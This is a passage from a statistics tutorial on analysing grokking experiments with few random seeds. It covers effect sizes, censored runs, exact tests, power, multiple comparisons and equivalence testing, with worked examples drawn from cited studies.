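Because d is divided by the spread between seeds, it depends on how noisy an experiment is. The next table compares mixing with one of the clamp experiments, in which Truong and colleagues raised the held norm by 15%. The clamp study doesn't report d, but the narrow intervals around its medians imply a spread between seeds of very roughly 500 steps, compared with about 7,200 in the mixing experiment.

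| Measure | Mixing (from means) | Norm held 15% higher (from medians) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 5,060 steps | 9,349 steps |
| Ratio | 1.35 | 3.29 |
| Log ratio | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Cohen's d | 0.70 | about 18 |

The clamp's d is some 25 times as large, although its effect in steps is less than twice as large. Most of the gap arises because the clamp experiment was less noisy, so it doesn't mean that the norm is 25 times as important as entropy. We can't use the ratios to rank the two causes either, because they would change with stronger mixing or a smaller rise in the norm, and no common scale equates 10% mixing with a 15% higher norm.

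The value of d also depends on which standard deviation is used, so a reported d is hard to interpret without its formula. The 95% interval for the baseline mean in the entropy study, 12,140 to 17,100 steps, implies a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps between ordinary runs. The runs with mixing must have varied more than twice as much to produce a pooled value of 7,200. Dividing the same delay by the standard deviation of ordinary runs alone would give a d of about 1.3 instead of 0.70. In paired experiments, some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which gives d / √(2(1 − r)) when the arms have equal spread and r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.8, a d of 0.70 becomes 1.11.

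### Runs that end before they grok

A censored run ends before the event of interest, so the researcher knows only that its grokking time exceeds the number of steps it ran. Truong and colleagues originally stopped their clamp experiments after 20,000 steps. Networks held 30% above the usual grokking norm had not generalized by then, and the team reported that a high norm prevents grokking. With a limit of 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 networks grokked at every learning rate. With 160,000 steps, every network grokked, the slowest in under 47,000, which showed that the high norm had only delayed grokking.

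The later paper says that no network at this norm grokked before step 20,000. That can be true only at the two lower learning rates, because the medians at the higher rates are 19,501 and 16,893 steps. A transformer without layer normalization nearly led to the same mistake. With its norm held 15% above the usual value, it appeared stuck after 30,000 steps, but all 16 runs grokked when training continued.

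Leaving out censored runs makes an arm look faster than it is. In the entropy study, two of the 30 norm-matched runs with mixing had not grokked by step 50,000, and the reported mean of 22,664 steps appears to cover only the other 28. Counting the two at 50,000 steps, the least they could have taken, raises the mean to about 24,500 and the delay from 8,304 steps to at least 10,100. But it also widens the spread between runs, so the standardized effect size d falls from the reported 1.55 to roughly 1.3.

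A Kaplan–Meier curve uses the information in censored runs without guessing when they would have finished. It estimates S(t), the share of runs that have not grokked by step t. If nᵢ runs are still under observation just before step tᵢ and dᵢ of them grok there, then

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

where the product covers every grokking step up to t.

The five networks with identical settings in the entropy study grokked at 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500 steps. Suppose the budget had been 20,000 steps and a computer failure had ended the third run at step 10,000.

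| Step | Event | Runs under observation just before | S(t) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,200 | One run groks | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 10,000 | One run fails | 4 | 0.80 |
| 11,300 | One run groks | 3 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 12,300 | One run groks | 2 | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |
| 20,000 | Budget ends | 1 | 0.27 |

The failed run counts in the denominator until it stops and then drops out. The median is the first step at which S(t) falls to one half or below, here 12,300. The restricted mean is the average time to grokking or to a chosen limit, whichever comes first, and equals the area under the curve up to that limit:

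9,200 × 1 + 2,100 × 0.80 + 1,000 × 0.53 + 7,700 × 0.27 ≈ 13,470 steps.

With the complete data available, it is possible to check how well each summary copes with the missing information.

| Summary | With the failure and the short budget | All five runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean of the runs that grokked | 10,930 | 14,260 |
| Median | 12,300 | 12,000 |
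| Restricted mean to 20,000 steps | 13,470 | 12,960 |

The median and the restricted mean change little, while the mean of the finished runs is much too low. The curve is reliable only if the reason for stopping a run has nothing to do with how soon that run would have grokked. This holds when a computer fails or a fixed budget runs out, but not when someone stops runs that look hopeless.

If all runs have the same budget and none fails early, the curve is the share of runs that have not yet grokked. The median comes from ranking the runs by grokking time, with unfinished runs last. As long as more than half have grokked, it does not depend on when the unfinished runs would have done so. Truong and colleagues describe two of their medians at the highest clamped norm as mild underestimates because a few of the 16 runs had not finished. The medians would be underestimates only if the calculation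 left those runs out.

The clamp experiments show that success counts depend heavily on the budget. The restricted mean depends on it too. At the lowest learning rate, with a limit of 20,000 steps, the networks held 30% above the usual norm would have a restricted mean of 20,000, only about 6,600 steps more than those held 15% above. With a longer budget, the two groups' medians differ by 14,500 steps.

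No single summary is enough when the curves of two arms cross. Howe's true grouping at full strength produced the earliest runs to grok, but two of its ten runs had not grokked by the end of training, whereas every plain run had. The treated arm is ahead early in training and behind later, so which arm appears faster depends on when the experiment stops.

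## Significance tests with few seeds

An effect size measures how large a difference is, and a significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce one at least that large. With three or five seeds per arm, that estimate depends heavily on which test is used, and some tests cannot reach the usual significance threshold whatever the results.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. A significant result does not mean that the treatment has a 95% chance of working, because the calculation starts from the assumption that it does nothing. As Krishnamachari notes, a large p is only an absence of evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, and with too few runs p is often large even when the effect is real.

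### The smallest p-value a design allows

Suppose three treated runs all take longer to grok than three untreated ones. If the treatment does nothing, every way of assigning the labels "treated" and "untreated" to the six grokking times is equally likely. There are (6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20 ways to choose the three treated times. Only one of these consists of the three longest times, so the chance of this result is 1/20. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, in which the treated runs are the three fastest, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. With three runs per arm, this test cannot give a smaller p-value, whether the gap between the arms is 100 steps or 100,000.

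In a permutation test with n runs per arm, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n. If the runs are paired by seed, the test instead flips the sign of each seed's difference. Two of the 2ⁿ sign patterns are the most extreme (all positive and all negative), so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

| Seeds per arm | Smallest p, unpaired | Smallest p, paired by seed |
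|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| 5 | 2/252 = 0.0079 | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| 6 | 2/924 = 0.0022 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| 10 | 2/184,756 = 0.00001 | 2/1,024 = 0.002 |

Pairing usually makes an estimate more precise, but it leaves fewer rearrangements to count. An exact paired test therefore needs at least six seeds per condition to reach a p-value below 0.05, while an unpaired test needs at least four.

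Fisher's exact test applies the same counting to the number of runs that grok within a budget. If 3 of 3 runs grok in one arm and 0 of 3 in the other, p is again 0.10. For 5 of 5 against 0 of 5, it is 0.0079. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. For example, 10 of 10 against 8 of 10 gives p = 0.47.

When each method has only a few seeds, a single poor one can make a significant difference non-significant. Nugent and Deng (*Procedural Adversarial Learning*, 2026) trained vision networks on deliberately difficult computer-generated scenes and measured the worst error that a search could find. They compared their method with four others on four tasks, using five seeds per method. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, all five of their seeds did better than all five of the rival method's, which gives p = 0.0079 regardless of the margin. On one task, estimating the orientation of surfaces,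 four of their seeds had the lowest errors but the fifth did worse than every seed of two rival methods. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten ranks between two methods, 38 are at least as extreme as that result, so p against those two methods rose to 38/252 = 0.15.

### What a t-test adds and what it assumes

A t-test can give a much smaller p-value with three seeds, because it uses the size of the gap as well as the order of the runs. Welch's version divides the difference between the means by its estimated standard error:

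t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within the arms. Suppose one arm groks at 10,000, 10,100 and 10,200 steps and the other at 20,000, 20,100 and 20,200. The standard error is about 82 steps, t is about 122, and p is about 3 in 100 million. A rank test on the same six numbers gives 0.10.

The extra evidence comes from the t-test's assumption that each arm is a sample from a normal distribution. Under that assumption, three runs within 200 steps of one another imply that a run 10,000 steps away is practically impossible. Grokking times often have long tails or two peaks, so that inference is unsafe.

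In the entropy study by Truong and colleagues, four of the five runs with identical settings grokked by step 12,300, but the slowest took 26,500 steps and accounts for 78% of the variance in grokking time. Taking logarithms, a common remedy for long tails, lowers that share only to 74%. If a treatment saved exactly 4,000 steps on every seed, an unpaired t-test on all five seeds would give p = 0.39. Without the slowest seed, it would give p = 0.007, although the effect is the same. The p-value from the rank test would change less, from 0.095 to 0.029.

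A distribution with two peaks can also make chance look like strong evidence. Howe's runs with the true grouping tended either to grok early or to stall. Suppose that half of all runs grok near step 5,000 and half near step 40,000, and that the treatment does nothing. With three runs per arm, in 1 experiment out of 32, all the runs in one arm will grok early and all those in the other will grok late. The spread within each arm is then small, so the t-test gives a p-value far below 0.001. Values that low should occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments when the treatment does nothing, so here they are more than 30 times too common.

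Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often significance tests raise false alarms in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, an early guide to seed counts in that field, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and tested for a difference between them. Any significant difference was a false alarm, because all the runs used the same algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's test raised a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time, possibly because the distribution of scores had two peaks. A bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time.

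The bootstrap redraws the observed runs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages form an interval, and the result counts as significant if the interval excludes zero. With only three paired differences, this test gives too many false positives. The chance of drawing the smallest difference three times is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end. The interval therefore runs from the smallest difference to the largest, and it excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. When there is no effect, this happens a quarter of the time.

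Du compared these methods on small gains in accuracy, with three seeds each. For one change to a text classifier, Welch's test gave p = 0.003 and an adjusted bootstrap interval excluded zero, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24. The smallest exact p for three pairs is 0.25, and Du's value is slightly lower because it was estimated from a random sample of flips. Du proposes claiming an improvement only if the interval is above zero and the sign-flip p is below 0.05. Three pairs can never meet this rule, so the fact that none of these gains met it tells us nothing about them, though Du presents it as a useful guardrail. Five pairs can't meet the rule either, because their smallest p is 0.0625, yet Du expects it to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds.

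The Mann–Whitney test, the usual rank test for two independent groups, also has assumptions. Krishnamachari points out that it compares medians only if the two distributions have similar shapes. In general it tests whether values in one group tend to be larger. A treatment that speeds up grokking for most seeds but stalls it for a few could therefore produce a significant result in its favour while raising the mean grokking time.

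### How many seeds a given effect needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. The next table gives the power of an unpaired, two-sided t-test at the 5% level for three values of Cohen's d, assuming bell-shaped data with equal spread in the two arms.

| Runs per arm | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
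| 10 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.87 | above 0.99 |

Ordinary runs in the entropy study had a spread of roughly 4,000 steps. With that much variation, a test with five seeds per arm would miss a delay of 4,000 steps about seven times in ten. With three seeds per arm, an exact rank test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large the effect.

For paired runs, Krishnamachari gives a simple rule. If s is the standard deviation of the per-seed differences and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, then 80% power takes about

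n ≈ 8 / (Δ/s)²

seeds. An effect as large as s needs about eight pairs by this formula. The true figure is ten, because the formula treats s as known. Krishnamachari's power chart comes with the advice that nearly 80 paired seeds can reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The formula gives 200, and the power with 80 is only about 0.4.

Colas and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. In the first, they used two copies of the same program to train a simulated robot to run, with five seeds each, and Welch's test gave p = 0.031. In the second, they compared two programs that did differ, and the test gave p = 0.1 with five seeds and 0.0037 with ten. They estimated the chance of missing a difference of the size first observed at 0.51 with five seeds and 0.19 with ten. Those figures match a one-sided test. For a two-sided test the chances are about 0.63 and 0.30, so ten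 seeds fall short of the 80% power that Colas and colleagues were aiming for.

Calculating how many seeds an experiment needs requires an estimate of the standard deviation across seeds, and small pilot experiments estimate it poorly. Colas and colleagues calculate that if five pilot runs underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, an unlucky but ordinary error, a researcher would plan for 7 seeds when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more seeds than the calculation prescribes. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, likewise found that estimates of power and sample size tend to perform poorly in conditions typical of political science.

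Nugent and Deng avoided the bell-curve assumption by simulating power from their own runs. They divided each method's five errors by their geometric mean to leave only the spread. They then drew new samples from these values, multiplied the rival method's samples by 1.5 and applied the rank test, 4,000 times in all. The test detected the 1.5-fold difference with probability 0.33 at five seeds per arm, 0.69 at ten and 0.84 at fifteen. These figures are rough because they all depend on the same five seeds per method.

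They then repeated the inconclusive comparison with fifteen seeds, and their method beat all four rivals with p no higher than 0.002. The effect hardly changed, going from a factor of 1.63 to 1.62 compared with ordinary training and from 1.40 to 1.35 compared with the best rival. Two of the fifteen seeds still failed badly, so the bad seed in the first experiment reflected a real instability in the method. Dropping it as an outlier would have made the five-seed result significant but hidden that instability.

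### Significant results from weak designs

A weak design can detect a small effect only by overestimating it. Suppose an intervention delays grokking by 2,000 steps, and the standard error of the estimated delay is also 2,000 steps. The estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 3,920 steps, from zero. Every significant estimate is therefore more than 1.96 times the size of the true delay.

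In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call it a Type M (magnitude) error when a significant estimate exaggerates the true effect, and a Type S (sign) error when it has the wrong sign. The average exaggeration and the probability of a wrong sign both depend on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error. The figures here assume that the estimate is normally distributed with a known standard error.

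| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average size of significant estimates, relative to the truth | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 2.8 | 0.80 | 1.1 times | almost none |

*Assessing Type S and Type M Errors*, from the University of Virginia Library, simulates an even weaker design, in which significant estimates average about eight times the true effect.

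Gelman and Carlin recommend such calculations before and after an experiment. But in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman wrote that he would not typically use them himself, since he prefers not to summarize data by significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by the gap between this advice and Gelman's practice. The arithmetic is correct regardless, but it is difficult to apply because it requires a guess at the true effect from outside the experiment. The observed effect is a poor guess, because selecting for significance has probably inflated it. Power calculated from the observed effect also adds no information beyond the p-value. If p is exactly 0.05, for example, that power is always about one half.

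The first mixing result in the entropy study could be exaggerated in this way. Even if the true effect equaled the observed d = 0.70, a two-sided t-test with ten seeds per arm would detect it only about 32% of the time. The true delay could plausibly be well below the reported 5,000 steps. The norm-matched arm, with 30 seeds, showed a longer delay, but it combined mixing with rescaling, so it does not replicate the first result.

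### One-sided tests and comparisons between p-values

Truong and colleagues report p = 0.044 for the mixing result. They state in their methods section that all such comparisons use a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which tests only for delays. The two-sided value is about 0.088, and a two-sided t-test calculated from the reported d gives about 0.13. The result passes the usual 0.05 threshold only because the test is one-sided.

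A one-sided test is legitimate if the researchers fix the direction in advance and would treat any result in the other direction as no finding. Krishnamachari recommends two-sided tests unless both conditions hold. The second very likely fails here, because if mixing had clearly sped up grokking, that would have counted against the entropy account. For the norm-matched arm the choice makes no practical difference, since a two-sided test only raises p from 0.00005 to 0.0001.

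Those two p-values differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, mainly because one arm had three times as many seeds and less spread. They are not good evidence that mixing delays grokking more when the norm is matched. The norm-matched runs took about 3,240 steps longer on average than the runs with mixing alone. The reported effect sizes imply a standard error of roughly 3,150 steps for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

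Gelman and Stern (2006) describe the general error in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (2016), Gelman compares two experiments with p = 0.005 and p = 0.2, whose estimates lie 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the two standard errors are equal, then in units of that standard error the difference between the estimates is 1.5 with a standard error of 1.4, which is consistent with noise.

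Causal claims often depend on comparing two effects. A researcher who manipulates quantity X and gets p = 0.01, then manipulates Y and gets p = 0.3, may conclude that X drives the outcome and Y does not. The data support that conclusion only if the two effects differ significantly. Suppose each manipulation has its own control, with n runs in each of the four arms and a standard deviation of σ across runs. The standard error of each effect is then σ√(2/n), and the standard error of the difference between the effects is σ√(4/n). Detecting a difference as large as one of the effects therefore takes twice as many runs per arm as detecting that effect, and detecting a difference half as large takes eight times as many.

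### Many candidates and pooled arms

Researchers can record dozens of internal quantities in every run, and each one they test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests of quantities that have no effect, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to 0.0025. With unpaired seeds, an exact test needs at least six per arm to reach that threshold, and six is barely enough.

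The same limit applies to the 16 comparisons by Nugent and Deng. Bonferroni would require p below 0.0031, but the smallest p-value possible with five seeds per arm is 0.0079, so none of their 13 significant results would remain significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant, suits this case better. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. The thirteenth threshold is 0.05 × 13/16 = 0.041, so all 13 results pass.

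Neither correction accounts for unreported tests. In a grokking experiment, the analyst can choose the accuracy threshold, the training budget, the summary of grokking time and the rule for excluding runs. If the analyst makes these choices after seeing the results, the real number of tests is larger than the number in the paper. Krishnamachari's remedy is to fix the primary measure and the exclusion rules in advance and to report every configuration.

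Pooling arms raises a similar problem, and Howe's claim that norm control prevents stalls depends on pooling. At full strength, each of the main methods had 0 stalls in 10 runs, compared with 2 in 10 without norm control (p = 0.47). Howe obtained p = 0.00077 only by pooling two methods at two strengths, which gave 0 stalls in 40 runs, compared with 6 in 20 without norm control.

The result depends on which runs are pooled. Pooling each of the two methods over the two strengths, but keeping the methods separate, gives a comparison of 0 of 20 against 6 of 20, with p = 0.020. The full pool omits a method that adjusted the strength of the added loss during training, and that method's first setting stalled on one seed in ten.

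Comparing seeds instead of runs weakens the evidence further. Four of the six stalls were at one strength and two at the other, so they occurred in four to six different seeds. Every seed that stalled without norm control did better with it, and the remaining seeds show no difference. A sign-flip test across seeds gives a p-value of 2/2⁴ = 0.125 if four seeds stalled and 2/2⁶ = 0.031 if six did. The evidence that norm control prevents stalls is suggestive at best, and much weaker than the pooled test's 1 in 1,300.

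### When three seeds are enough

Few seeds can suffice if each one receives several doses of the treatment. Suppose a researcher predicts that a higher weight norm delays grokking and clamps three runs per seed at a low, a medium and a high norm. If the norm has no effect, the three grokking times are equally likely to come out in any of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The chance of the predicted order in each of three seeds is

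(1/6)³ = 1/216 ≈ 0.005.

A two-sided version of the test, which also counts the exact reverse order in all three seeds, gives a p-value of 0.009. With two doses, all three seeds show the predicted order by chance one time in eight.

In Truong's split-run experiment, all 12 seeds had the predicted order at each modulus. The probability of that happening by chance at one modulus is (1/6)¹², or about one in two billion, so three seeds would already have been convincing.

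For a fixed number of runs, adding doses lowers the chance of a perfect order much faster than adding seeds does. With 12 runs, the options are:

| Doses per seed | Seeds | Chance of the predicted order in every seed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 in 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 in 1,296 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 13,824 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 in 518,400 |

But a perfect order is also less likely when the doses are close together, even if the effect is real. Suppose the highest dose delays grokking by four times the noise in a single run. With only the lowest and highest doses, a seed's runs come out in the right order 99.8% of the time. Adding a third dose halfway between them lowers this to 84%, so all three seeds are in order only about 60% of the time. A test that counts how many pairs of doses are in the right order allows for an occasional swap, so it suits closely spaced doses better.

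Testing more doses shows the shape of the relationship, such as whether the delay rises steadily or only beyond a threshold, but measuring how much the effect varies between networks requires more seeds. An experiment with 12 doses and one seed could produce an extremely small p-value and still describe only one data split and one set of initial weights.

The choice of which runs to count must not depend on their results. Howe reports that stronger doses of the true grouping sped up grokking more in the seeds that grokked, and gives one seed whose time fell from 5,100 passes over the data to 2,850 and then 2,000 as the dose rose. If dose had no effect, a single seed would still show this order one time in six. Across all ten seeds, including stalled runs, the median ratios to plain training were 1.17, 1.22 and 0.80, which do not fall steadily as the dose rises.

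Howe also finds that the speed-up grows as the norm is held lower, and writes that this pattern needs no significance test. Five arms, from no norm control to a clamp at 45, fall in the predicted order, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. However, the arms use different methods, so they are not five doses of one treatment, and two of them had very different speed-ups at almost the same norm.

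### What a small p-value leaves open

A small p-value applies only to the two arms being compared. In Howe's comparison, 22 of 30 runs grokked with the true grouping and 0 of 20 with random groups (p = 0.00000013). With plain training, 10 of 10 runs grokked, a higher rate than with the true grouping (p = 0.17). The first p-value is evidence that the content of the groups matters, but not that the true grouping improves on plain training.

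The p-value also doesn't show which of the treatment's effects changed the outcome. The p-value of 0.0001 for mixing at the baseline norm makes chance an unlikely explanation for the delay. But mixing could act by keeping entropy high or by disturbing the gradients, and the p-value can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict a delay in the same arm. Raising the number of seeds from 30 to 300 would make the p-value far smaller under either explanation.

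## Showing that a quantity makes no difference

Calling a quantity a mere correlate implies that changing it would not change the outcome. Researchers often support this claim with a test that found no significant difference, but a test can miss a real effect when the runs are too few or too noisy. With three seeds per arm, a two-sided exact rank test can never reach the 5% level, so treating its result as evidence of no effect would rule out every quantity tested, including real causes.

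An experiment can rule out effects larger than a stated size, called the equivalence margin δ, but it cannot prove that an effect is exactly zero.

### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) adapts the standard method to training runs. An equivalence test assumes a difference of at least δ and looks for evidence against that assumption, whereas an ordinary test starts by assuming no difference.

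1. Before the experiment, choose δ, the largest difference that will still count as none.
2. Reduce each run to one number, then calculate the difference Δ̂ between the arms and its standard error SE.
3. Test whether the true difference is greater than −δ, using t = (Δ̂ + δ) / SE.
4. Test whether it is less than δ, using t = (Δ̂ − δ) / SE.
5. Claim equivalence only if both one-sided p-values are below 0.05.

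Checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ is equivalent to running the two one-sided tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test cuts off 5% at one end. Running two tests needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim requires both to succeed.

In one of Knopov and Shvai's examples, the two small image classifiers in each of ten pairs had the same seed but different optimizers, Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent. The mean difference in accuracy was −0.0002, and the reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.0043. With a margin of δ = 0.01, the two one-sided tests give t-values of 2.29 and −2.38, with p-values of 0.024 and 0.021. The optimizers are therefore equivalent in this setting to within one percentage point of accuracy.

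A difference can be statistically significant, negligible, both or neither, and the paper has examples of all four. The language tasks compare two learning rates for fine-tuning, and the last row compares two ways of training an image model.

| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero | Equivalent within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizers, image classifier | −0.0002 | −0.0080 to 0.0077 | No | Yes |
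| Learning rates, inference task | 0.0040 | 0.0028 to 0.0052 | Yes | Yes |
| Learning rates, sentiment task | 0.0084 | 0.0067 to 0.0101 | Yes | Not established |
| Training methods, two runs each | 0.0056 | −0.032 to 0.043 | No | Not established |

A nonsignificant result could belong to the first row or the last, and only the interval distinguishes them.

### How many runs equivalence takes

Suppose the two arms have the same true mean, and the outcome has standard deviation s between runs. With n runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n). In large samples the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it fits inside the margin if

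|Δ̂| < δ − 1.645 SE.

The estimate falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The test therefore has 80% power when δ − 1.645 SE equals 1.282 SE. Writing the two constants as z₀.₉₅ and z₀.₉₀ and solving for n gives

n = 2s² (z₀.₉₅ + z₀.₉₀)² / δ² ≈ 17.1 (s/δ)².

For s = 0.0136 and δ = 0.01, this is 31.7, which rounds up to 32 runs per arm. Knopov and Shvai use the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s, and get 33. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs. For runs paired by seed, the variance of the per-seed differences replaces 2s², and the number of pairs is about 8.6 times that variance divided by δ².

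The last row of the table comes from an earlier study by Knopov, which compared two training methods for image classifiers that also flag unfamiliar images. The outcome was the probability that a model ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. The study trained two networks with each method, and the equivalence test at δ = 0.01 gave p = 0.33. With s = 0.0080 and two runs per method, the 90% interval typically extends about 0.023 either side of the estimate. That is more than twice the margin, so the test could show equivalence only if the runs gave unusually similar results. In simulations with this amount of noise, that happened about 3% of the time. Knopov and Shvai calculate that 80% power would have required 12 runs per method.

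The figure of 12 assumes that the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, it would take about 42. Because the estimate of s came from only two runs per method, the number needed for identical methods could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to about 430.

### Noise from seeds and noise from test items

A test score varies for two reasons. Retraining with a new seed changes the network, and a different choice of test items would change the score of the same network. If σ² is the variance from seeds and v the average variance from items, and every run has its own test sample, then

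Var(Δ̂) = 2(σ² + v) / n.

A larger test set reduces only v, while more runs reduce both terms. In Knopov's study, v was about 14% of the total, so adding images would have helped little.

All runs usually share one test set, so an unlucky choice of items shifts every score in a similar way, and subtracting one arm from the other cancels much of that shift. The spread between runs already includes whatever does not cancel, so the formula should include only s². For the sentiment task, a separate term for the items would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per arm to 20. Without that term, the conclusion applies only to that test set.

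### The formula on a thousand trained networks

Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. They repeatedly drew two groups at random, so that the true difference was zero, and counted how often the test found equivalence. With the recommended 33 runs per group and a margin of 0.01, the rate was 79.9%, against an intended 80%. They also shifted one group by exactly δ, which makes any finding of equivalence an error. The error rate never exceeded 5.5%.

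Planning from a small pilot worked less well. Estimating s from five runs per group, then drawing the recommended number of fresh runs from the same collection, led to a successful test only 60% of the time. A small sample underestimates the variance more often than not, and in this collection a few seeds did much worse than the rest. A pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. Using an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate raised the success rate to 78%, but it also raised the typical recommendation from 24 runs per method to 39.

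Knopov and Shvai warn that rare failures can also produce false findings of equivalence. This matters for grokking, where some runs stall. In Howe's experiment, 2 of 10 networks with the true grouping at full strength did not grok in time. If the true stall rate is 20%, about a third of five-run experiments will include no stalled runs, and the treatment may then look harmless.

### Clipping the norm of a transformer

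Several null results about norms rest on nonsignificant tests. Verma (2026, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*) trained four-layer transformers with layer normalization on addition modulo 97. Their attention heads behaved alike at first and later diverged. Verma measured this divergence by how much attention entropy varied between heads, and recorded the peak value.

The experiment had three groups of ten seeds at each of two weight decay strengths, 60 runs in all. The first group trained normally. In the second, Verma re-initialized two of the eight heads at the epoch when each seed's divergence peaked. In the third, Verma clipped the weight norm at that epoch to the seed's median. The pooled results for peak divergence follow.

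| Comparison | Mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Re-initialized heads minus control | −0.038 | −0.057 to −0.020 |
| Clipped norm minus control | −0.017 | −0.036 to 0.0005 |
| Clipped norm minus re-initialized heads | 0.023 | −0.004 to 0.044 |

Verma concludes that the divergence depends on the structure of the heads and not on the size of the weights, because clipping had no significant effect (p = 0.094). An equivalence test would not support the claim about weight size. Suppose the smallest effect that matters is 0.019, half the effect of re-initialization. The 90% interval for clipping runs from about −0.034 to just below zero, so clipping could have had almost nine-tenths of the effect of re-initialization. With this much noise, establishing equivalence would take about 42 independent pairs, but Verma has 19 pairs that share ten seeds.

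The direct comparison between the two interventions is better evidence. At the stronger weight decay, the peak was 0.048 higher with clipping than with re-initialization (p = 0.0014), so re-initialization probably has the larger effect there. But Verma designated the pooled comparisons as confirmatory, and the pooled interval includes zero. The published figures imply that at the weaker decay both interventions lowered the peak by about 0.02.

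Verma's main analysis makes three comparisons for each of five outcomes, so the Bonferroni threshold for its 15 tests is 0.05/15 = 0.0033. This correction protects against false claims of an effect but not against false claims of no effect, because a stricter threshold makes nonsignificant results more common. Fifteen separate claims of equivalence would each need a 99.3% interval instead of a 90% one. A single claim that all 15 differences are negligible needs no correction, because every difference has to pass its equivalence test.

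Even a precise null result would have supported only limited conclusions. Verma clipped the norm once and let training continue, so the norm could recover. Clipping would have barely changed a network whose norm was already near its median. Truong and colleagues, discussing this experiment, point out that layer normalization also weakens the link between the total norm and the outputs. Finally, Verma measured divergence between heads, whereas the dispute over the norm is about when networks grok.

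### Rescaling the features before neural collapse

When a classifier keeps training long after it has fit its data, it can undergo neural collapse, in which the internal signals for images of the same class converge to nearly a single point and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found that collapse tends to occur when the feature norm, the average length of the signals entering the last layer, reaches a particular value. To test whether the norm triggers the collapse, Rupa trained networks on handwritten digits for 200 epochs, saved them, multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3, 1 or 3, and then continued training with squared error as the loss. The table gives means over three seeds, along with the standard deviation of the time to collapse, which is counted from the rescaling.

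| Factor | Feature norm after rescaling | Epochs until collapse | Feature norm at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 117 ± 6 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 87 ± 35 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 117 ± 46 | 1.05 |

The norm returned to about the same value in every arm, and the differences in timing were not significant (p > 0.2). Rupa concludes that training returns to the characteristic norm, and that reaching it does not cause the collapse.

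The first part of this conclusion is well supported, but the second part needs an interval. Assuming the arms are independent, the 90% interval for the change in timing is about −28 to 88 epochs for the smaller norm and −43 to 103 for the larger one. Elsewhere in the study, the average time of collapse varied by 90 epochs over a tenfold range of weight decay, and Rupa counts that as a real influence on timing. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that the feature norm affects timing about as much as that change in weight decay did. With a margin of 45 epochs, half the size of the weight decay effect, the formula gives about ten seeds per arm.

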